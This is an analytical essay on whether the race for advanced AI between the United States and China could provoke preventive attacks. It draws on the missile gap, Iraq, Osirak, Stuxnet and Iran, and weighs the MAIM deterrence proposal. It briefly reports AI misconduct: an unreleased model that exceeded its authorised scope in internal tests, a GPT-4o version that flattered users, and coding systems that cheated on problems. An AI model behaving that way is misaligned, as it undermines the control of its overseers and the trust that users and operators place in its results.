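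Leads in AI have been short so far, but people did most of the research during that period, and laboratories sold access to their best models soon after finishing them. The record is therefore weak evidence about a leader that automates its research and keeps the results secret. Analysts should start by assuming a lead of months and raise that estimate if the leader's progress accelerates, the gap in ability widens and the leader stops releasing its best systems.

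### The advantage that leaders believe in

Fearon's case against a decisive nuclear advantage is the strongest part of this evidence, but it will reassure only governments that accept it. Mueller argues that leaders act on the advantage they expect, and their expectations come from a biased source. Companies have good commercial reasons to promise investors a transformation, and Mueller points out that the US government has a relatively small voice, even if it wanted to dampen the excitement. A planner in Beijing who reads what American laboratories publish about their own products may expect a much larger advantage than Fearon does.

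Other beliefs could make conflict less likely. Mueller notes that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control an AGI owned by a private company. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy adds that leaders can picture a nuclear war clearly but have only a vague idea of life after losing an AI race, which might turn out to be tolerable. That should make them reluctant to risk war to avoid losing.

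States may start to react long before anyone has a new weapon. Pimpale expects a power that merely believes its deterrent is in danger to build more warheads, allow less time for decisions, and rely more on launching as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. Its rival might see these steps as preparations to strike. To predict whether a government will attack, an analyst has to use that government's own estimate of the advantage in the inequality, even when the engineering evidence supports a much smaller one.

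## Finding out how far a rival has got

A government's estimate of a rival's AI depends on what its intelligence services can see. Satellite photographs can show a data centre but not the idea that makes a model better. In a collection with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, because analysts could count missiles, whereas most progress in AI is in data sets, private code and computing clusters.

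### What outsiders can see

| Evidence | Can an outsider see it? | How well it tracks capability |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power use | Yes | Fairly well over years, poorly over months |
| Chip purchases | Mostly | Fairly well, unless the rival smuggles chips, rents them abroad or makes its own |
| Released models | Yes | Well as a minimum, badly as a maximum |
| Publications | Yes | Moderately, because the best methods may stay secret |
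| Staff movements | Partly | Weakly, though they show a laboratory's priorities |
| How the rival uses its computing power | Rarely | Well |
| Algorithms | Only through spies or leaks | Very well, in combination with computing power |
| Unreleased models | Only through spies, leaks or announcements | Very well |

*The ratings are rough judgements.*

Computing power, or compute, is the best visible indicator. Miles Brundage notes that American companies such as Nvidia produce most of the advanced AI chips together with TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. Large data centres also need construction sites and huge amounts of electricity. Governments can therefore make informed estimates of a rival's total compute. This will get harder if China makes more of its own chips, although a leading-edge chip factory is so expensive that it is difficult to hide.

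Total compute is still a poor measure of capability. A company may run a data centre in another country, which obscures who controls it. The same chips can be used to train a new model, serve customers or do military work, and Brundage doubts that an outsider could tell which from visible signs alone. Better algorithms also produce more capability from the same hardware.

Suppose an analyst knows a laboratory's compute to within 20 per cent. The analyst also knows that between a fifth and three-fifths of it goes into training new models, and that the laboratory's algorithms are between one and three times as efficient as published ones. The highest estimate of the laboratory's effective training effort is then 13.5 times the lowest. Even if the analyst knew the compute exactly, the highest estimate would still be nine times the lowest.

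A rival's silence about its research can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Silence from AI laboratories is weaker evidence, because they also hide their methods from commercial competitors.

Spies can fill some of these gaps. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), expects China to follow technical developments inside American laboratories closely, because the laboratories' security is probably too weak to prevent it. Brundage cites reports that a hacker got into OpenAI in 2023 and that a Chinese national stole trade secrets from Google in 2024. But predicting what a rival's technology will do is harder than finding out what the rival is building. Delaney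 points out that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could have good intelligence on American laboratories and still be surprised. An algorithmic breakthrough could also surprise it, though Delaney thinks this unlikely because progress has been steady.

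### Models that nobody has released

Released models are the easiest evidence to collect, because an intelligence service can buy access to them and run its own tests. These tests establish only the minimum a rival can do. In 2025 that minimum may have been close to the rival's actual capability. Brundage observed that American companies had sometimes held finished models back for many months, but that outside testing before a release now took only days or weeks.

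In autumn 2026 the difference was larger. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) said that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. About a week later OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026). Many contain proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

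A foreign analyst who judged OpenAI by its products that month would have underestimated it. Outsiders learned about these models from a newspaper and from the company itself, and they would probably have neither source for a laboratory working secretly for a defence ministry. The size of the underestimate in military terms is harder to judge, because the manuscripts are evidence of mathematical ability, which may or may not carry over to cyber operations or targeting. A general would also not want to use a model that still exceeds its instructions.

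Public tests also struggle to measure the strongest models. METR, an American research organisation, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The strongest models had already reached that level. An outside government could therefore know that a rival's model had passed the limit, but might not be able to tell whether it could do three days of work or three months.

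### No agreed finishing line

Longer tests would help, but they would not show when a rival had reached AGI, because there is no agreed definition of it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps requires autonomous reasoning, learning and planning in many fields, and expects this in 15 to 30 years. Brundage finds the term too vague to rely on, and his forecast for 2027 covers only work done on a computer. Fearon uses "AGI" for everything from present language models to superintelligence. Depending on the definition, the same system could be a precursor to AGI, the first AGI, or a later one.

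Even with a shared definition of AGI, it would be hard to tell how far a rival has got, because AI's abilities arrive gradually and unevenly. When the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949, the United States detected the radioactive debris and knew that its monopoly was over. AI progress has no comparable event. Delaney argues that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme, because supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities. Even AI self-improvement is a matter of degree, with no clear starting point. The leader could also expand its computing power and training runs in small steps, so that its rival had no obvious moment to react.

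This makes it harder for a government to decide that it is time to attack, but it also lets an alarmed government believe that it is almost too late. Analysts would do better to look for particular abilities in a rival's AI, such as doing most of the rival's AI research or finding mobile missile launchers in satellite images.

### Attacking a rival that is not arming

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro analyze what can happen when a state can arm in secret. In many earlier models of preventive war, power shifts by itself, as when one economy outgrows another. They argue that most large and rapid shifts result from military investments, which a government can choose not to make. If its rival can see that choice perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace holds. If the rival cannot see it, the government may be tempted to arm secretly and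 reveal the weapon only once it is finished. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the government is arming.

The political scientist David Lake explained in a response on the blog Duck of Minerva that, in this model, new military investments strengthen a state only after a delay, during which its rival can still attack on favorable terms.

A simplified version shows why innocent states get attacked. Let L be the threatened state's loss if the other side secretly completes its weapon, and c the cost of a preventive war that would stop it. Suppose the threatened state has found no evidence but puts the chance that the other side is arming at q. Attacking is worthwhile if

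qL > c

If L is 0.3 and c is 0.1, the threatened state attacks whenever it thinks the chance is above one in three.

The suspected state can work this out too. If the threatened state expected it never to arm, there would be no attack, and it could profit from arming in secret. If the threatened state expected it to arm, an attack would be certain and the investment would be wasted. When detection is poor, the only stable outcome is for the suspected state to arm just often enough to keep q at one in three, and for the threatened state to attack some of the time. Two out of three attacks made without evidence then hit a state that is not arming. If the war costs only 0.05, five out of six do. Debs and Monteiro also find in their full model that the more effective a preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming.

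They apply the model to Iraq. The United States invaded in March 2003, saying that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Iraq had hidden weapons work from inspectors in the 1990s, so American officials were not reassured when inspectors found little before the war. They also expected a quick and cheap victory, which means a low c in the model, so even a moderate suspicion was enough for them to invade.

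Scholars disagree about whether uncertainty caused the war. Spaniel, a political scientist writing on the same blog, objects that Saddam Hussein took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before the fighting began. If the United States could still have learned more by negotiating, uncertainty does not explain why it stopped trying. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq* (2023), a review of the debate after 20 years, describes one group of scholars who see the invasion as an understandable mistake, made in the fear that followed the September 11 attacks. Others give more weight to the aims of officials such as Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz than to security. Iraq shows that a powerful state can attack on a false suspicion, but this disagreement makes it weak evidence that better intelligence would have prevented the war.

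The case also differs from the American rivalry with China in the size of c, because China can retaliate with nuclear weapons and Iraq could not. The suspicion required for a missile strike on Chinese laboratories would therefore be very high or impossible to reach. A 5 per cent suspicion would be enough for a covert cyberattack if the attacker's own losses from it were a twentieth of the loss it prevented.

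Uncertainty can make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* relaxes the usual assumption that states know how power will shift, and has them estimate the shift from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems can still cause war, but less often than the standard models predict. This result is about doubt over how far power will shift, whereas Debs and Monteiro study doubt over what a rival is hiding. AI creates both kinds of doubt. A government has a reason to wait if it is only unsure how useful AGI will be, but a reason to hurry if it suspects a secret programme.

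### The missile gap

American estimates of Soviet missiles between 1957 and 1961 show how much a threat can grow when evidence is scarce. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In February 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that mass production of ICBMs had begun. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, report that the agency's analysts accepted this claim as fact. The main estimate that followed, finished in February 1960, compares with reality like this:

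| Date | Actual launchers | Launchers projected by the intelligence agencies | Launchers projected by the US Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

*Figures from Parkinson and Potter.*

The agencies' forecast of how many Soviet missiles would be in service by mid-1961 was too high by a factor of 35 to 50, even though they could follow the test flights quite well. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts expected 30 to 40 tests by the following summer. There had been only 25 by August 1959, and the panel correctly concluded that the Soviets were not running a crash programme. But the analysts assumed that a missile under continued testing would go into service in large numbers, and they did not know that the Soviet Union had decided to deploy very few of that model. Nobody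 had identified an operational launch site when the estimate came out. Someone who counts AI chips today can make a similar mistake by assuming that the owner will use them in the most threatening way.

Analysts filled gaps in the evidence with their beliefs about Soviet intentions. The low end of the projections was based on the assumption of one missile factory, and the high end on two. The Air Force accepted that there was no crash programme, but its intelligence chief believed that Moscow wanted decisive superiority, so he predicted far more missiles for the later years. British analysts had very similar raw intelligence but came closer to the truth about Soviet ICBMs because they started from different assumptions.

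Politics made the estimates hard to correct. In 1959 the defence secretary told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. A year later his successor said there was no gap, because analysts now considered what the Soviets intended to do as well as what they could do. Senators suspected that officials had changed the method to make the threat look smaller, and questioned the CIA's director for most of a day. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), an internal talking paper, concedes that the estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it. It says the crisis arose because Soviet missile and space successes impressed everyone, including the estimators. This conclusion suited the CIA, but it also fits the sequence of events.

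The first successful American spy satellite mission, in August 1960, reduced the uncertainty about Soviet missile numbers. But according to Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, only a mission in late 1961 proved that there were no ICBMs hidden in unexplored parts of Siberia. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's overview for the CIA, explains that the real missile gap favoured the United States. It adds that the alarm of 1957 had led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. The United States did not attack, so the episode is better evidence that uncertainty about a rival's strength causes arms races than that it causes wars.

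### Would faster progress end the uncertainty?

Kreps thinks that uncertainty about AI is more dangerous than AI itself. In what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", governments expect a transformative technology but cannot tell how close their rivals are, so they assume the worst. She compares this to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Because a longer period leaves more chances for a disastrous mistake, Kreps favors moving through it quickly, provided that the main governments can follow each other's progress.

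Kreps also expects AGI itself to reduce misunderstandings. Leaders could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and even partly similar forecasts on both sides would help diplomats. Fearon argues in the same collection that no AGI could predict whether the United States and China will be at war in a given year, because too many invisible interactions affect the outcome. Kreps's idea requires only rough probabilities, so this objection doesn't defeat it. But a government would still have to trust the forecasts during a crisis, when it would have strong reason to suspect manipulation.

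Brundage thinks the speed of the race is itself the danger. Companies skimp on safety to keep up with each other, and in 2025 the written policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did. Armed forces that automate under the same pressure risk a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before anyone understands what is happening. Fast progress also gives a frightened government less time to check its fears. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and new strategic thinking, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

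Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expect AGI at different times. If it is 15 to 30 years away, as Kreps assumes, a slower pace could mean decades of uncertainty. If Brundage's date of 2027 is right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, so hurrying would gain little.

Kreps's argument also depends more on openness than on speed. Fear of a missile gap faded because the United States got better cameras, and a faster Soviet programme would have made that fear partly justified. A sudden shift in power is more dangerous than a gradual one, so a faster race might replace a long period of doubt with a short one in which the motive to attack is much stronger. Kreps assumes that governments will be able to see published test results, computing power and information about new models. The events of 2026 suggest that test results and released models are becoming less informative as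 AI improves. She acknowledges that a state that opens up alone may put itself at a disadvantage, and that China might prefer secrecy.

Brundage points to signs that companies are rushing their testing, but these are better evidence for accidents than for war between states. He reasons that if companies were testing faster because they had become better at it, they would be fixing more of the known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and several coding systems cheated on the problems they were given.

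Three kinds of evidence would help to decide between them:

- **Disclosure.** If laboratories and governments reveal more as progress speeds up, Kreps's route becomes more plausible. If they release their best models later or not at all, faster progress is making the uncertainty worse.
- **Agreement between estimates.** American and Chinese analysts could each estimate the abilities of the same laboratory every few months. Kreps's argument predicts that their estimates will converge as AGI approaches.
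- **The causes of incidents.** If the most serious confrontations over AI start with a government misreading its rival, uncertainty is the main problem. If they start with untested systems or decisions made too quickly, speed is. Investigators would need to compare fast and slow periods with similar numbers of systems in use, since more systems will produce more incidents at any speed.

### When better visibility makes an attack more likely

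Satellite photographs corrected American fears in 1961, but they also confirmed that the United States was ahead. According to Bird and Bird, this exposed Khrushchev's bluff just as the Berlin crisis was nearing its peak. Moscow lost a deterrent that had depended mainly on Americans overestimating Soviet forces. Satellite photographs also showed where the launchers were. Parkinson and Potter report that analysts firmly identified the launch complex at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, only after a satellite mission in 1962. The Soviets had so few launchers in service that each one the Americans found was a significant part of the Soviet force.

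AI has the same problem. An image that shows the size of a data centre also shows its location, power lines and cooling equipment. A hacker who can watch a training run may be able to corrupt it. Delaney notes that those who want rivals to be able to sabotage each other's AI projects might even choose weaker cybersecurity on purpose. Rivals could then see more, and their cyberattacks would work better, which might make them less likely to use missiles. But the laboratory would also be less protected against an attacker who had misjudged the threat. Monitoring under an agreement would have to let rivals observe a project without helping them attack it.

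Openness may also have a limited effect because the United States could not easily choose to hold back on AI. In the model by Debs and Monteiro, transparency keeps the peace because a state that knows it will be caught decides not to arm. But American companies build stronger AI models for commercial reasons, and the military advantage comes with them, much as it does with economic growth. If China could see everything in American laboratories, the laboratories would probably continue their work, and China would only know more precisely how far behind it was.

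The effect of better visibility therefore depends on the rival's actual progress. If American laboratories are a few months ahead and far from any decisive military use, accurate information would give Beijing a good reason to wait. If they have automated their research and their lead is growing, accurate information would turn Beijing's vague fear into a well-founded one, and might also help it choose targets.

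## Judging whether a preventive attack would work and what it would cost

A government that fears a rival's AI and knows where the data centres are still has to decide whether attacking them would leave it better off. Five questions help to judge any such plan, whether the attacker is trying to stop a rival from pulling ahead or, as a leader might, to preserve an AGI monopoly:

1. How much time would the attack gain?
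2. How quickly could the rival rebuild?
3. Would the models survive, and the knowledge of how to make them?
4. How likely is the rival to retaliate?
5. Would the conflict stay limited?

### What a delay is worth

An attack that only delays a rival's AI project is worth much less than one that stops it for good. The table shows how much less for a government that expects to lose 30 per cent of everything in dispute from a permanent shift in power, and that weights each year 0.9 times as much as the year before.

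| Delay | Highest cost at which the attack is still worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5% |
| 1 year | 3% |
| 3 years | 8% |
| 10 years | 20% |
| Permanent | 30% |

*Illustrative calculation, assuming that the attack is certain to work. Costs are shares of everything in dispute.*

If the attack has only a 50% chance of working, every figure halves. A government with these expectations should accept hardly any risk of a major war to gain six months.

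A short delay could be much more valuable if the danger lies in one country's lead over the other. If American laboratories lead by four months and China delays them by six without slowing its own, China comes out two months ahead and may avoid the whole loss. But the United States could sabotage Chinese projects in return, and if both sides lose six months, American laboratories are four months ahead again.

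The war between the United States, Israel and Iran offers some early evidence on how long a damaged data centre stays offline. In March 2026 drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare* reported that the outages disrupted banking and airport services and closed the UAE stock market for two days. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the centres were still offline in mid-September. Half a year is longer than some estimates of the American lead in AI. However, repairs in a war zone are slow, and a company has little reason to hurry if drones may strike again.

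An attacker would also have to destroy a large share of the rival's computing power to slow its research. A company that uses 40 per cent of its chips for training and the rest to serve customers could, in principle, lose 60 per cent of its chips and still train as fast as before by cutting off its customers. But the surviving sites might not be suitable for large training runs, and an attacker would target the sites that are.

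The models are much harder to destroy, because a model is a file and a laboratory can keep copies in several places. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) describes customers losing data for good, but a careful laboratory would keep a copy of its most valuable product elsewhere. Its researchers would also remember how they made the model.

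### Sabotage, cyberattack and open force

Covert sabotage is the easiest kind of attack to begin but probably the hardest to make decisive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that engineers may mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault, because training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes. But developers follow a model's performance closely and can go back to the last sound version, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

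An open cyberattack on a data centre or its power supply can do more damage, but the victim will notice it and look for the culprit. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the US government declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike does the most physical damage and is the hardest for the victim's leaders to ignore.

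| Option | Likely delay if it works | Likelihood of retaliation | Chance of a wider war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | Weeks to months | Low while it stays secret | Low, unless the victim takes it for the start of something larger |
| Open cyberattack | Months | High, probably in kind | Moderate |
| Strikes on data centres and power plants | Months to a few years | Very high | High between nuclear powers |

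*Rough judgements based on the evidence in this section.*

The risk in the last column depends heavily on whether the two countries are already fighting. Delaney thinks China would find attacks on AI facilities in America much less outlandish if a war over Taiwan had begun. The drones hit Amazon's data centres the day after a war had started for other reasons. An analyst who watches only for a surprise attack in peacetime could miss the more likely case, an attack on AI facilities during a war over something else.

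### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

No state is known to have attacked a rival's AI project to prevent a shift in power, so the best evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Iraq never rebuilt it. Using Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme where none had existed. Iraq had to enrich uranium, which was slower than making plutonium in a reactor, and it wasted much of its effort, but ten years later it was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Defenders of the raid can reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The attack delayed Iraq's progress towards a bomb, but it also gave Iraq a stronger motive to build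 one and taught it to hide its work.

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The attack succeeded in avoiding open conflict, but it delayed Iran's enrichment program only briefly. MIRI estimates that the worm affected about 11 per cent of the vulnerable centrifuges, and Iran replaced the broken machines and went on to install many more.

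In June 2025 Israel and the United States openly attacked the same programme, destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating. US intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months before the attack, and in nine months to a year after it. That estimate had not changed after two months of a second war, which began in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. The bombing therefore added roughly half a year to the time Iran would need once it decided to build a weapon.

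Iran's most valuable material, about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, apparently survived. It is enough for ten bombs if enriched further, and much of it is probably in tunnels that American bombs cannot reach. Israel's killing of leading scientists may have done more harm than the official estimate shows. David Albright, a former UN weapons inspector, told reporters that bombs can destroy know-how, the practical skill needed to make a weapon work, even though they cannot destroy knowledge.

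The attackers also lost track of the programme. Before June 2025, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iranian facilities almost daily. In November 2026, The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported that inspectors still did not know where the enriched uranium was or what condition it was in. They had planned to inspect a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. They have never seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The bombing is only part of the reason inspectors know so little. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Iran let them back into some undamaged sites in autumn 2025, then abandoned the arrangement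 when UN sanctions returned.

The second war has been expensive and has not changed Iran's position. Iran severely restricted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. It also fired on its neighbours' refineries and tourist attractions, which Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes as a strategy of answering military strength with economic pain. In July 2026 US intelligence analysts judged that further strikes were unlikely to soften Tehran's terms, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). Iran International's *Tasnim says US targeted civilian boats, denies speedboat were hit* notes that some Iranians have argued since the first attack that the country should reconsider its policy of not building a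 bomb. The strikes may have prevented a bomb, since nobody knows what Iran would have done without them, but they clearly did not settle the matter. Fifteen months after the first attack, President Trump was threatening to bomb yet another site, Pickaxe Mountain, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

These cases are famous, so they may not be representative. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps gathered a fuller sample by looking for every occasion between 1941 and 2000 on which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They then compared these pairs of states statistically with pairs in which neither state considered an attack. Three conditions made an attack, or serious consideration of one, more likely: the two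 states had fought before, the state with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic, and the two had very different foreign policy interests. All three would apply to an American attack on China, whose soldiers fought Americans in Korea, but only two would apply to a Chinese attack on the United States, which is not highly autocratic.

*Attacking the Atom* (2011), by the same two scholars, finds that preventive attacks can delay a nuclear programme but are an unreliable way to end one. This record may overstate how well such attacks work, since governments tend to strike where they expect to succeed. Attacks are also rare, and several took place within the same few wars, so one or two cases could change the statistical results noticeably.

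### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The comparison with Iran understates how hard AI is to stop in one respect, because nobody can be sure of having found every copy of an AI model. An enemy that reached Iran's uranium could carry it away, and Iran would need years to replace it. But AI is easier to stop in another respect, because the largest data centres use so much power and give off so much heat that burying them would be very difficult, whereas centrifuges fit inside a mountain.

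Bombing an enrichment plant affects few people outside the nuclear programme, but a data centre that trains AI models may also run systems for a bank and a hospital. A strike on such a data centre would hurt civilians immediately and might look like an attack on the whole economy.

The most important difference is that Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons, and neither did any of the other targets that Fuhrmann and Kreps studied. We therefore cannot infer from these cases how often a state would attack a rival able to destroy its cities. The closest precedent is probably the American debate in the early 1960s over whether to cripple China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. Washington decided against it, even though China could not then have retaliated with nuclear weapons, as it could today.

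### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and the technology executive Alexandr Wang believe that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They argue that a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence will prefer to disable the rival's project. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the superintelligence, and would endanger everyone, including its own allies, if it lost control. They expect that no government will dare to bid for dominance, since each knows that the others think this way. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age.

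Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the position of the United States and China, because AI projects are so easy to damage. Above-ground data centres cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and disloyal employees could still get in.

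They do not expect this deterrence to stay stable by itself, so they propose several ways to maintain it. Each side should make clear which steps it would take, from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally missile strikes, so that the other does not mistake a limited attack for the start of a general war. Both should get better at cyberattacks on AI projects, which would make missiles less necessary. Neither should fortify its data centres, a rule modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. New data centres should be built far from cities. Governments should keep advanced chips away from extremists and reckless regimes, on whom deterrence may not work. Inspections, perhaps carried out by AI systems that report only whether a site complies, would help distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial ones.

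This proposal predicts that threats or acts of sabotage will stop any one country from developing superintelligence alone. It also recommends that governments want this outcome and keep their projects open to attack. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the original paper blurred the prediction and the recommendation, and a defender of MAIM who commented on their essay admitted that the paper could have been clearer. Someone could accept either one and reject the other. Most of the objections below are to the prediction, but those about intelligence and escalation also count against the recommendation.

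### Objections to MAIM

**There are too many targets.** Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI facilities in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MIRI adds that the hardware is spread over several companies and varies in design, so the victim could contain a cyberattack before it reached most of the machines. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the most advanced projects still need enormous sites and fragile supply chains, which powerful states could block for months or years. Their reply is persuasive for a single project with a few giant sites, but less so for a country with several leading companies, because a rival would have to stop all of them at about the same time.

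**A rival has no obvious moment to attack, because AI progresses gradually.** Even a general improvement in programming makes a model better at AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at AI research that large numbers of AI systems carry out with no human involvement. They expect such a process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. MIRI thinks the process could go faster, and that waiting until it starts leaves almost no margin for error.

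Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have hinted that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how devastating it would have to be. This is a fair point about threats in general, but someone has to decide to launch a cyberattack, whereas a company can automate its research one task at a time for commercial reasons, without anyone deciding to cross a line.

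**Intelligence is too poor.** Mazarr doubts that any government would know enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war, and fears that each side would watch the other with an "intensity verging on paranoia". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself causes fear and bad information, with or without MAIM. That is true, but MAIM could still make false alarms more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja want international norms to become more accepting of sabotage, which would lower the cost of attacking on suspicion. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a lower cost means that more of the attacks hit states that are not arming.

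Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the threat of sabotage to push governments towards inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot see without inspections. The American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to MAIM, offers a partial test. Inspectors had been visiting Iranian sites almost daily, but the attacks ended inspections at the most important ones. A rival of equal power might bargain differently, particularly if it could demand inspections in return, but the Iranian case is discouraging.

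**Sabotage could escalate.** If the first attack fails, the attacker has to give up or escalate. MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to hurt the rival in other ways. Sabotage that only delays a project is weak denial, so MIRI expects governments to turn to punishment, which is more likely to lead to war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that escalating in steps gives the other side time to see how serious the threat is and to back down. They also regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total dominance, which they consider the real aggression.

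A victim is unlikely to see it that way, and the example MAIM's proponents give weakens their case. If vague American nuclear threats have kept rivals from attacking the power grid, similar threats could keep China from attacking data centres. MAIM requires that Chinese threats deter the United States while American threats fail to deter China.

**The leader may finish before anyone stops it.** A state that reached superintelligence quickly enough could prevent the attack meant to stop it, so Mazarr thinks the threat of attack would encourage racing. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) makes a related argument, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A state that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if the sabotage took place, so it may as well try to finish.

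If success is worth 20 times what the project costs, trying is worthwhile unless the chance of being stopped is above 95 per cent. No past form of sabotage has been that reliable. Leaders would give up at a lower chance of being stopped if they dislike risk or expect the attacker to destroy more than the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money and time protecting its project, and might choose slower and safer methods to avoid provoking its rivals. If it kept fortifying its sites and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least know its intentions. This is a reasonable case for using threats to slow a race, but in making it Hendrycks and Khoja give up much of the original claim that no power would dare to race. Threats also give the leader a reason to hide its work, which worsens the problem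 of poor intelligence. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes protecting AI projects so well that attacking them would be pointless.

### How likely is it?

Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), has tried to put a number on the descriptive claim. He assumes that the United States leads and breaks the claim into three premises:

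| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China will attack and delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |
| All three | about 25% |

On the second premise, he weighs China's distrust of American promises against its fear of escalation and its hope of catching up by copying or stealing American models. On the third, he thinks the American public cares far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and that by limiting its own AI, China could make it easier for Washington to back down. But hawks might prevail, or Washington might think China was bluffing, because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

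The 25 per cent figure is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. If each estimate falls by ten percentage points, the result is 15 per cent, and if each rises by ten, it is 39 per cent. Delaney also treats the premises as largely independent, although he notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate. The second premise requires an actual attack, so the table leaves out the outcome that supporters of MAIM most want, in which the threat alone is enough to deter.

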